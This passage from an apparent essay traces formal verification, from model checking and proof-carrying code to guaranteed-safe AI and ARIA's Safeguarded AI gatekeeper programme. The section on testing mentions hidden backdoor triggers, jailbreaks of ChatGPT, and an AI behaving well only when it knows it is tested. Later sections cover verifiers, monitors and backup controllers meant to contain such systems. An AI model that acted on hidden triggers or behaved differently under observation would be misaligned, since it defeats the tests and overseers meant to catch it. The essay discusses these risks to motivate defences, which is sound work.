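4. In the second case, both consumers go on to take a portion, and n falls to −1.

The system has only nine reachable states, and the last is forbidden. The model checker reports the sequence "A checks, B checks, A takes, B takes". A tester might run the program thousands of times without seeing this order. If the programmer makes checking and taking a single indivisible action, three states remain, and n is not negative in any of them.

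Larger programs have far too many states for this. Three 32-bit variables have 2^96 possible combinations of values, or about 8 × 10^28. Model checkers can often treat large groups of states together, but developers may still have to check a simplified model instead of the code. Another option is bounded model checking, which follows executions only up to a fixed number of steps. Patrick Cousot points out in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* that this is not a proof, since an error may occur after the last step examined.

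### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed another automatic technique, abstract interpretation, in the 1970s. The tool follows a simpler description of the variables' values instead of the exact values. This description covers all the exact values and possibly some others, so if it contains no error, the program has none.

The simplest description is an interval, which records only the lowest and highest value that a variable can have. For example, take the correct division program with the divisor fixed at 3 and a between 0 and 255:

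1. Before the loop, r is between 0 and 255.
2. Inside the loop, the guard r ≥ 3 narrows this to between 3 and 255.
3. After the subtraction, r is between 0 and 252. This lies within the range from step 1, so more passes cannot add any new values.
4. After the loop, r < 3, so r is between 0 and 2.

The tool has proved that 0 ≤ r < 3 without anyone writing an invariant. For q, the upper limit would rise by 1 with every pass, so the tool jumps to "0 or more". This jump, called widening, loses precision to ensure that the analysis stops. With the faulty guard r > 3, the last step would give r a range from 0 to 3, and the tool would raise an alarm.

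However, it also raises alarms about correct programs. Intervals cannot record how two variables are related, so if b can be anything from 1 to 255, the tool can infer from the guard r ≥ b only that r is at least 1. It then calculates that r − b could be as low as 1 − 255 = −254, and warns that r may become negative. This is a false alarm, because r never does. A description that also records differences between variables would avoid it but require more computation. Intervals can't express a = q·b + r either, so the tool would prove only part of the specification. Astrée, an analyser from Cousot's group that Airbus has used on flight-control software, combines many kinds of description to keep false alarms rare.

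Cousot regards all formal methods as abstract interpretations that differ in where the description comes from. In deductive verification, a person writes it as an invariant, and that invariant was too weak to exclude the impossible state with q = −1.

### Rice's theorem

Engineering cannot remove all these limitations. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Meeting the specification of division is such a property.

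A tool that could always decide whether a program meets the division specification could also always decide whether a program stops. Suppose someone wants to know whether a program H stops on a certain input. They write a new program that runs H on that input, ignores the result, and then divides a by b correctly. This new program meets the specification, in the sense of total correctness, only if H stops. The tool's result for the new program would therefore show whether H stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

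So every tool must make a trade-off. Bounded model checking can miss errors, and abstract interpretation can raise false alarms. Full model checking works only for programs with a manageable number of states, and deductive verification requires people to supply invariants and sometimes parts of the proof. Although the theorem is about programs with unlimited memory and a real computer has a finite number of states, there are far too many states to check them all.

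The theorem does not rule out proving a given program correct. It also applies to programmers who derive their programs, but they avoid the difficulty by helping with the proof at every step and writing only programs they know how to prove. Someone verifying finished code must work with the program as written, and may have to find invariants its author never thought about.

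## The case for untrusted producers and small checkers

Anyone who relies on a verified program also relies on the people and tools that verified it. KeY and the SMT solvers behind Dafny and Why3 are large programs that may have bugs, and few users could repeat a proof with thousands of manual steps, like the one for TimSort. People in a third tradition avoid this problem by asking whoever supplies a result to also supply a certificate, which is evidence that lets someone else check the result without trusting its producer. The trusted base, everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold, can then shrink to a small checking program and a statement of what it checks.

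### Finding and checking

Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two who dislike each other sit together. We can draw this as a graph in which each guest is a vertex and an edge joins any two who dislike each other. The host needs to colour the vertices red and blue so that every edge has one red end and one blue end. If a program answers only "impossible", the host has to trust the answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses this problem to introduce algorithms that return a certificate with every answer. The certificate is the colouring if one exists, and otherwise an odd cycle, which is a closed route along an odd number of edges.

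For example, take five guests with the edges A–B, A–C, B–D, C–E and D–E. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Colour A red.
2. Colour A's neighbours, B and C, blue, and record that they got their colours from A.
3. Colour D red because of B, and E red because of C.
4. Look at every edge. D–E has two red ends, so trace D and E back to A and return the cycle A–B–D–E–C–A.

To check the certificate, the host confirms that its five edges are in the graph and follows them round the cycle once. If A is red, then B must be blue, D red, E blue and C red, so A must be blue, which is a contradiction. The same happens if A is blue. The host doesn't need to understand the algorithm or know that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. The algorithm's designer needs that theorem to be sure of always finding a certificate.

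Finding the answer is also quick in this case, so the certificate mainly saves the host from having to trust the program. With three tables, finding an answer is much harder than checking one. No known algorithm quickly finds a three-colouring in every large graph that has one, but checking a proposed colouring still only requires looking at each edge once.

Division needs no separate certificate, because anyone who receives q and r can check that q·b + r = a and 0 ≤ r < b. This check would catch every wrong answer from the faulty program with the guard r > b.

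McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. Two of these researchers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, made certificates a design principle of their software library LEDA after finding a bug in its test for whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges. Certificates also let developers test a program on any input, including those for which nobody knows the right answer. But each check covers only one output, and a user who rejects an output is left without an answer, which is acceptable for a seating plan but less so for an aircraft's flight controls.

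### Proof-carrying code

Someone who is about to run a stranger's program many times needs a certificate for the program itself. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed such a scheme for operating systems that let applications install their own machine code inside them. This makes the code fast, but a mistake in it could overwrite the operating system's memory. Proof-carrying code works in five steps:

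1. The consumer, here the operating system, publishes a safety policy. It consists of a formula generator, a set of logical rules, and a precondition that will be true whenever the operating system calls the code.
2. The producer writes the code and runs the generator on it. The resulting formula, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula by any available means and attaches the proof to the code.
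4. The consumer runs the generator on the code it has received, and checks that the attached proof is a valid proof of the resulting formula.
5. If it is, the consumer runs the code as often as it likes, without any run-time checks.

The consumer has to recompute the formula in step 4, because otherwise a producer could attach a valid proof of something irrelevant.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the operating system keeps a table with an entry for each user process. An entry consists of a tag at some address p and a data word at p + 8. The installed code may read both, but it may change the data only if the tag is not 0. So the precondition is that p and p + 8 are readable, and that p + 8 is writable if the tag is not 0. The following code, simplified from their assembly language, adds 1 to the data if the tag allows it:

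```
s := p + 8
p := memory[p + 8]
t := memory[s − 8]
p := p + 1
if t ≠ 0 then memory[s] := p
```

The generator calculates backwards through the code, much as Dijkstra did with weakest preconditions. Each read adds the condition that the address is readable, and each write adds the condition that it is writable. The result, in terms of the original p, is

readable(p + 8) ∧ readable(p + 8 − 8) ∧ (memory[p + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 implies writable(p + 8))

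This becomes the precondition once p + 8 − 8 is simplified to p. Because the machine's 64-bit arithmetic wraps round, the proof also uses the fact that p is a valid register value. Necula and Lee's checker, which is about five pages of C code, accepted the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

If an attacker tampers with the code or the proof on its way to the consumer, either the check fails or the code still obeys the policy. If the attacker removes the test t ≠ 0, the generator produces a formula that requires p + 8 to be writable in all cases. The old proof doesn't prove this formula, and no valid proof can, because the formula doesn't follow from the precondition. If the attacker alters the proof instead, the checker rejects it unless the result is another valid proof of the same formula. If the attacker changes p + 1 to p + 2, the formula stays the same and the check succeeds. The code then behaves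 differently but still accesses only the memory it is allowed to.

A digital signature would detect all of these changes, but it shows only where the code came from. An honest programmer can still sign an unsafe program by mistake.

### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee tested their scheme on packet filters, which are small programs that decide whether an application wants a packet of data arriving from the network. The operating system runs a filter on every packet, so speed is important. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte working area, and write only to the working area. It also allowed only forward jumps, so that every filter was certain to stop. They wrote four filters in assembly language for common kinds of network traffic:

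| Packets accepted | Instructions | Total size with proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, thousands of times as long as the checker took. It occasionally got stuck until someone added another fact about arithmetic.

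The researchers then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded at their university. Their filters were about ten times as fast as equivalent filters for the BSD Packet Filter, a standard system that interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs. Necula reports in *Proof-Carrying Code* that they were also twice as fast as filters written in a safe subset of the language Modula-3. They beat the closest competitor, software fault isolation, which inserts checks into machine code, by about 25%.

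Checking a proof takes time at the start, but the faster filter soon makes up for it. The TCP filter made up the time after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD system, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The university's network carried about a thousand packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took under half a minute.

Necula and Lee had tuned their filters by hand, while a compiler had translated the Modula-3 versions, so some of this speed came from the tuning rather than the proofs. The comparison with fault isolation is fairer because it used the same hand-written code with checks added, so 25% is probably the best estimate of what the proofs saved.

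The filters were also easy cases because they contained no loops. Necula and Lee certified one routine with a loop, a 39-instruction checksum that ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, but they had to write its loop invariant by hand and send it with the code. They considered the need for loop invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically, as it is in the other two traditions.

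### Proof assistants

The idea of a small checker is older than proof-carrying code. In the 1970s, the British computer scientist Robin Milner and his colleagues in Edinburgh built LCF, a proof assistant (software for writing formal proofs). In LCF, a theorem is a value of a special data type, and only a small core of the program, the kernel, can create such values. Each function in the kernel applies one rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorems "P implies Q" and "P" and returns the theorem "Q". The rest of the system can search for proofs in any way, since a bug there may prevent it from finding a proof but cannot produce a false theorem.

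LCF does not need to keep a proof once it has the theorem, so an outsider has to trust the kernel or run everything again. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who started the proof-checking project Automath in the late 1960s, inspired a stricter requirement. This de Bruijn criterion requires a proof assistant to write out complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. Sceptics can then write their own checker, and Necula and Lee thought a checker for their proofs was something any programmer could write. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) names Coq and Twelf as systems that produce such proofs.

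### Compilers and solvers

A proof about source code does not carry over to the machine code if the compiler has a bug. Proving the compiler correct is possible but very hard, and every change to the compiler means redoing the proof. In 1998, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed in *Translation Validation* to check each translation instead. After every run of the compiler, an analyser compares the source program with the translated one. If it can show that the translation refines the source, it writes out a proof for a simple checker to confirm. Otherwise it produces a counterexample in which the two programs behave differently.

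The example compiler translates SIGNAL, a language for systems that react to a stream of inputs, into C. One short SIGNAL program reads a number such as 3, outputs 3, 2 and 1, and then reads the next number. The C version needs several steps for each output, so the analyser compares the two programs' variables only at one chosen point in the C loop. The analyser uses refinement to test an existing translation, whereas in a derivation the programmer uses it as a guide from one version to the next.

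In proof-carrying code, Necula and Lee's generator produced the formula, and people supplied only the loop invariants. Pnueli and colleagues mistakenly believed that people had to produce the formula by hand, and they thought full automation gave their own method an advantage over proof-carrying code.

Later work applied translation validation to ordinary compilers. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, compared programs before and after each pass of the GNU C compiler, without help from the compiler. Other researchers used the method on seL4, an operating-system core whose C code had already been proved correct. According to the Hasp Project's lecture slides, *Formal Verification of Compilers*, they validated almost all of seL4's 9,500 lines at the compiler's first level of optimisation, but only about 55% at the second. The remaining 45% may well be correct,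 but the proof for the C code doesn't cover the machine code compiled from it.

Satisfiability solvers now produce certificates too. They decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. If so, that choice is the certificate. If not, the solver can write out a list of conclusions that ends in a contradiction. For instance, suppose that three guests A, B and C all dislike each other, and let a, b and c mean that each of them is red. Every edge must have at least one red end and at least one that is not red. The solver's list might have two lines:

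1. a is true. (If it were false, b and c would both have to be true, and the edge B–C would have two red ends.)
2. Contradiction. (Since a is true, b and c must both be false, and B–C has no red end.)

The checker works out the reasons in brackets itself, by following forced choices until two of them clash. The solver may have explored millions of dead ends before finding its list, but the checker does not have to examine them. In LRAT, a common format for such proofs, each line also lists the earlier lines it depends on. This makes checkers so simple that researchers have proved some of them correct.

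### What the recipient still has to trust

A certificate guarantees only what the consumer's policy requires. Necula and Lee's policy for packet filters covers memory and termination, so a filter that rejects every packet would pass. The consumer could publish a stronger policy, and Necula and Lee suggest rules such as always releasing a lock before some later action. But a stronger policy is closer to a full specification, and compliance with it is harder to prove. The consumer still has to decide what to require, and this will also be true of attempts to extend certificates to AI systems.

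The formula generator is also part of the trusted base, because a bug in it would lead the producer to prove, and the consumer to check, the wrong formula. Appel (2001) notes in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that the generator in one proof-carrying system for Java was 23,000 lines of C.

Appel solved this by removing the generator. His policy defines in logic how each machine instruction changes the registers and memory. An instruction that breaks the policy, for example by reading forbidden memory, has no next state. A program is safe if it never reaches a state without a next state, and the producer has to prove this. The rules for calculating backwards through the code, which the consumer previously had to trust, become lemmas that the producer proves.

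Appel and colleagues reduced the trusted base of such a system to below 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for the earlier Java system and 50,000 to 200,000 for ordinary Java systems. They mention that the first web browsers with Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 36,000 lines would contain twelve such bugs and 2,700 lines about one. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small trusted base can still contain a mistake, and people have found flaws in small proof checkers. The safety specification takes up 1,865 of the trusted lines and mostly describes the Sparc processor, so if that description is wrong, even a perfect checker will confirm the wrong theorem.

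The smaller trusted base made the proofs much harder. By 2001, Appel's group had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs and still could not handle data records that a program modifies after creating them. The project's web page, Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, identifies a 2010 paper as the one that combined all the pieces. Klein and Nanz, with colleagues in Munich, kept the generator but proved it sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They demonstrated this on a simple assembly language, with a policy about arithmetic overflow.

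Proofs can also be very large. Necula and Lee warned that theirs could grow exponentially with a program's length, especially if the program has many branches in a row. They suggested adding invariants between the branches to divide one big proof into several small ones. A producer can also leave out parts of a proof that the checker can reconstruct, but this makes the checker more complicated. Appel and colleagues preferred larger proofs and a simpler checker.

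Sometimes only one answer to a yes-or-no question has a short certificate. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a satisfiability solver to study whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red and blue so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible when n is 7,824, and the certificate is a list of 7,824 colours. Adding the number 7,825 makes it impossible, and the solver's proof of this took up almost 200 terabytes. The researchers checked the proof by computer, but it was too long for a person to read.

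### How the producer finds the proof

Rice's theorem applies to producers as well, so any automatic prover will fail on some safe programs. But a producer can change the program to make the proof easier. For example, if it is hard to prove that an array index always stays within bounds, the producer can insert a run-time check just before the array access. The check slows the program slightly but makes its safety easy to prove. People who must verify a finished program without changing it don't have this option.

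The producer can obtain the proof in either of the two traditional ways. Necula and Lee wrote their filters first and then ran a theorem prover on them, which is after-the-fact verification. For larger programs, Necula thought it more promising to have a compiler build the proof while it translates the program. He had already built such a compiler for a small language. It turned a proof that the source code was type-safe into a proof about the translated code. This is much closer to correctness by construction, since each translation step preserves a property the program already has.

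The consumer runs the same check whether the producer derived the system or verified it afterward, and doesn't need to know which. The producer's choice then depends only on which method uses fewer of the producer's resources. The producer could also be an AI system.

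## The case for guaranteed-safe AI

In proof-carrying code, an operating system can safely run an untrusted program because a small checker has accepted the proof that came with it. Some AI researchers want to treat AI systems similarly. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of such proposals. They think anyone who builds a sufficiently dangerous AI system should have to show that it is safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. The paper's 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and several people who had already published proposals of their own.

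### Why tests are not enough for them

Developers usually test an AI model before release by trying many inputs and by red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues think, as Dijkstra did about programs, that testing can reveal faults but not rule them out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safety measures within a day. Someone could also plant a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when it receives a secret trigger, and some backdoors can be made cryptographically hard to detect.

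Conditions after release may also differ from those in the tests. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to sharing the road with them, and a failure rate measured earlier would no longer apply. A capable AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during tests. Running more tests of the same kind would not solve either problem.

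Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes the kind of guarantee he would prefer. A test estimates how often a model misbehaves on a finite list of questions. He wants to know that, for every starting condition C in an infinite family,

P(the AI system does something unsafe, starting from C) ≤ p

where p is a limit chosen in advance. Sampling alone cannot establish this.

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to keep testing. They recommend using the best methods available at any time, and they describe ways to get more out of tests. For example, if two detectors each miss one obstacle in a thousand and fail independently, both will miss only one in a million. But this conclusion depends on that independence, and they expect strong guarantees for more dangerous systems to require an explicit model of the world.

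### A world model, a specification and a verifier

By their definition, a guaranteed-safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** establishes how well the AI system meets the specification in the world model, and provides evidence that others can audit.

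The specification should reflect how much risk society is willing to accept, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few, like the intervals in abstract interpretation.

For example, suppose an AI system controls the gate of a reservoir above a town. Every morning, it decides whether to open the gate for the day. A very simple world model might have four rules:

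1. If the reservoir is low and there is a storm, it becomes high.
2. If it is high and there is a storm, it overflows, even if the gate is open.
3. If it is high and there is no storm, opening the gate makes it low again. Otherwise nothing changes.
4. Whatever happened before, the chance of a storm on any day is between 0 and 1%.

The specification requires that a reservoir that starts low have at most a 1% chance of overflowing within 30 days. Suppose the AI system always opens the gate when the reservoir is high. An overflow then requires storms on two days in a row. For any particular pair of consecutive days, the chance of this is at most 1% × 1% = 0.01%. There are 29 such pairs in 30 days, so the total chance of an overflow is at most 0.29%, and the system meets the specification. If the system never opened the gate, any two storms would cause an overflow. With a 1% chance of a storm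 each day, the chance of at least two storms in 30 days is about 3.6%, so this system would fail.

The calculation uses only one fact about the AI system, which is that it always opens the gate when the reservoir is high. Proving even this can be hard if the system is a large neural network. The alternative is to check each morning's decision before it takes effect.

The paper's appendix gives the definition in symbols. Let π be the rule the AI system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed and done so far.

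- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because the exact probabilities may be unknown, like the chance of a storm.
- The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to π and m. Here, ψ(π, m) is the highest probability of an overflow that the world model allows.
- The verifier V calculates or estimates this number and returns a range for it, here 0 to 0.29%.

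The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in a permissible set, which here contains the ranges that do not go above 1%.

### Three strengths of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the AI system always meets its specification in the world model. If storms could never happen on consecutive days, the verifier could prove that the reservoir never overflows.

A weaker guarantee is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, such as the 0.29% above. "Sound" means that the true probability in the world model cannot exceed the bound.

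The weakest kind of guarantee is an estimate that converges on the right answer with more computation. For instance, a computer could simulate many 30-day periods and count the overflows, but the resulting estimate might still be too low when somebody stops the simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues allow such estimates because it may be impossible to find a proof or to define harm formally. But they write that a strong guarantee requires at least a formula for how much the verifier has not yet covered after a given time. A regulator would therefore need to ask whether a "guaranteed" system has a proof, a good estimate, or something in between.

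### What comes from proof-carrying code

Each part of this design has a counterpart in proof-carrying code:

| Proof-carrying code | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|
| Safety policy | Safety specification |
| Meaning of each machine instruction | World model |
| Proof checker | Verifier |
| Untrusted code | Untrusted AI system, or one of its outputs |

The world model is much harder to write than a description of a processor like the one Appel's group used. Ordinary software has to be correct relative to a fixed, known machine, but the designers of an AI system, especially a robot, know its surroundings only partly. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) calls this perhaps the most important difference between verifying the two. If the designers left the world model out, they could still require the system to open the gate when a sensor reads "high",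 but they could not require that the town stay dry.

The verifier also does more than Necula and Lee's checker, because it both finds the evidence and checks it. For a formal proof, only the checking has to be trustworthy, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. An estimate from simulations has no such proof, but a later edition of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) suggests that the producer could instead supply a record of the computation. The checker would confirm that the random numbers came from a public source and that the recorded steps are valid.

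The proposal draws less on refinement. Dalrymple and colleagues say that their approach "remains agnostic" about how developers produced the core AI system. The guarantee holds even if nobody can explain how the system works, provided that the verifier can use the world model to show that the system meets the specification. They recommend using formal methods when designing AI components and list correct-by-construction program synthesis among related work, but their definition requires neither.

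In one of their examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The specification requires the two programs to be equivalent and the new one to be free of certain security flaws. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. This is close to the translation validation of Pnueli and colleagues, with a language model in place of the compiler. Another example is an AI system that designs interventions to stabilise the Earth's climate, for which the world model would have to predict how the climate responds to each intervention. Both fit the definition, but only the first resembles anything formal methods have been used for before.

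### Machines that demand proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, build directly on Necula's work. They want hardware that operates only when given a proof. AI chips, for example, would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the chip's specification. Each machine would enforce a rule, which Tegmark and Omohundro call a provable contract. Further contracts would control how people can change the rules, for instance by setting a voting procedure.

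They illustrate this with terrorists who use AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. The design software would release only designs with a safety proof, the DNA synthesis machine would also require a proof, and the drones would require one before taking off. The attack could therefore fail at any of these stages.

Tegmark and Omohundro trust proofs because even the most intelligent AI system cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. This is true, but as with Dijkstra's division program, a proof applies only to machines that behave as it assumes. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a paper co-written with Tegmark and Omohundro. The remedy they describe is to specify and verify the hardware too, including sensors that erase secret keys if someone tampers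 with them. This would make attacks harder, but the guarantee would then depend on the physical model of the hardware.

How developers make the system also matters more in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan than in the 2024 paper. They predict that powerful systems with such proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inside of a language model looks far too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful methods and turn them into ordinary code with a proof. They add that it is often better to create the code and the proof together, as Dijkstra recommended. In their plan, the producer therefore derives the code along with its proof, and the user checks the proof with a small program. But the most capable AI systems in use are still neural networks, and nobody has turned one of them into verified code.

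The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The paper argues that a hostile AI will very likely find the weaknesses in any system that has no proof of safety. That is a good reason to want a proof, but it does not show that one can be obtained. The plan also depends on global standards, because attackers could avoid the lock by buying powerful chips from a manufacturer that left it out.

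### Verified AI

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) starts from after-the-fact verification. A conventional verifier receives a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. These correspond closely to the AI system, world model and safety specification in guaranteed-safe AI. Seshia also co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI.

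Seshia and colleagues stayed closer to the design-time tradition, arguing that verification should ideally be part of the design process, so that the system is correct by construction. For a learned component, this would mean choosing the training data, model structure and training method with the specification in mind. They acknowledged that there was no theory yet for designing whole systems this way from learned and ordinary components.

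They also suggest specifying the whole system instead of the learned part. Nobody knows how to define precisely which images show a pedestrian, but it is fairly easy to require that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object. The car's vision software then doesn't need its own exact specification.

A design-time proof depends on assumptions about the environment, so Seshia and colleagues want the system to monitor these assumptions while it runs. The reservoir's guarantee, for example, assumes that the chance of a storm is at most 1% a day. If that holds, the chance of three or more storms in a given fortnight is below 1 in 2,000. An operator who saw three storms in the first fortnight would have good reason to doubt the world model, and therefore the guarantee.

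Switching the AI system off at this point could be dangerous, for instance if it is driving a car. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a trustworthy backup system that can take over and bring the car to a safe state. They also suggest approving an AI system only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or hand over control. Safety over a shorter period is easier to verify because fewer things can happen.

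### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple had the chance to try these ideas at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, as the first director of a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. His 2024 thesis for the programme describes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only within agreed limits. The plan was as follows:

1. AI models help human experts write a world model and a safety specification for one task, such as balancing an electricity grid. People review every change.
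2. Developers adapt a powerful AI model into a system that can do the task and is easier to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that this system meets the specification.
4. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, checks the result.
5. The system goes into use only if the proof is valid.

Dalrymple added in the later edition that a verifier could also check the system's decisions in real time. If it could not verify the main controller's decision, a backup controller would take over. The backup would perform less well but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. In the reservoir example, the main controller might decide to keep the gate closed to save water for generating electricity. If the verifier could not prove that this is safe, the backup would open the gate.

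In Dalrymple's example specification for such a system, the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. By this standard, a controller that never does anything is perfectly safe, even if it fails to prevent a flood. The plan therefore also had to specify what counts as success at the task, and the programme aimed to show that verified controllers could outperform existing ones.

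The plan also had a political purpose. In Dalrymple's model, countries and companies would have good reason to agree to use the most powerful AI only inside guaranteed systems if two conditions held. Making unrestricted AI safe would have to take less than 15 years of research, and the guaranteed systems would have to deliver more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value in the meantime. The thresholds depend on his modelling assumptions, but they explain why ARIA wanted demonstrations in industry as well as theorems. Dalrymple and colleagues add that certificates could help rivals cooperate, since each side can check the same proof without trusting the other.

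### From guaranteeing AI to verifying software

ARIA planned to give one organisation £18 million for the programme's machine-learning work from early 2026 to the end of 2027, and invited full proposals by 1 October 2025 (ARIA, 2025). In November, it cancelled this part of the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for would probably soon exist anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping immediately.

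ARIA later dropped its planned second round of funding for guaranteed AI in physical systems such as electricity grids. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the gatekeeper was meant to give people much safer access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot would. This assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved the assumption. That is a problem for the original plan because a gatekeeper cannot stop someone who has access to an equally powerful system without one.

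Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. Her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models, specifications and proofs. It also states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann still hopes to extend the programme to physical systems later, including ones with a main controller, a monitor and a backup. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

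The plan still relies on a small checker after all these changes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, includes the slogan "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". AI systems will search for the proofs, and a compact kernel will check them. But most of what ARIA now wants to verify is ordinary software, such as the programs that protect the networks of power stations. Verifying such software is much closer to what Necula and Lee did in 1996 than to proving that an AI system will not harm anyone. ARIA dropped the larger demonstrations before they had properly begun, so the programme has not shown whether the gatekeeper plan would have worked.

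The call provides for three to six "Blue Teams", which will build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and one "Red Team", which will attack it. They will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a system, one week to attack it and one week to review the results. ARIA explains that verified software still needs such attacks because its specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real one, or the trusted base may contain a false assumption. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* also admits that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system remains hard.

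The proofs are meant to stop attacks that exploit faults in code. ARIA estimates that such attacks cause 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Even complete success would leave many other attacks possible, such as tricking employees into revealing their passwords.

The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page does not yet list the successful teams, but invites more Blue Teams to apply at any time. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice about the call, *ARIA*, gives the next cut-off date as 31 October 2026.

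## The case against relying on program proofs

ARIA wants a Red Team to attack software even after a checker has accepted its proofs. Some critics think proofs are so limited that most of the effort spent on them is wasted. They have argued that people have no reason to believe a proof nobody reads, that no proof can establish what a physical machine will do, and that software became reliable without proofs.

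### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, start from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem, which takes more than a published proof. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. In a later case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider only after a third group confirmed the American result with another proof.

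Mathematicians therefore come to believe a theorem gradually. Its author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate the theorem, generalise it and use it in their own work. If the theorem is false, one of them will probably find out.

Program proofs get none of this attention. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody will explain those lines to a friend or borrow an idea from them, so people can only accept them on blind faith or not at all. De Millo and colleagues also didn't expect such a verifier to work, and predicted that the message for a real program would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

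However, a program can check a proof that nobody reads. Milner's LCF worked this way in the 1970s. Such a program would have rejected Kempe's proof at the step that doesn't follow, whether or not anyone found the theorem interesting. In 2005, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a proof of the four-colour theorem that the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, checked in full. Proofs about programs have since become far longer than De Millo and colleagues imagined. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announces proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, all checked by Rocq. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* puts their length at about 180 million lines. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need almost six years to get through them.

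The checker can't establish whether the specification describes what people wanted, though. De Millo and colleagues point out that people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. A supporter of verification also distinguished coding errors from specification errors in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, a set of letters printed in the same journal in November 1979. Specifications for real systems can be long and peculiar. The French railways' payroll, for instance, used more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill. Many people need to read, use and argue about a specification like this, as mathematicians do with theorems.

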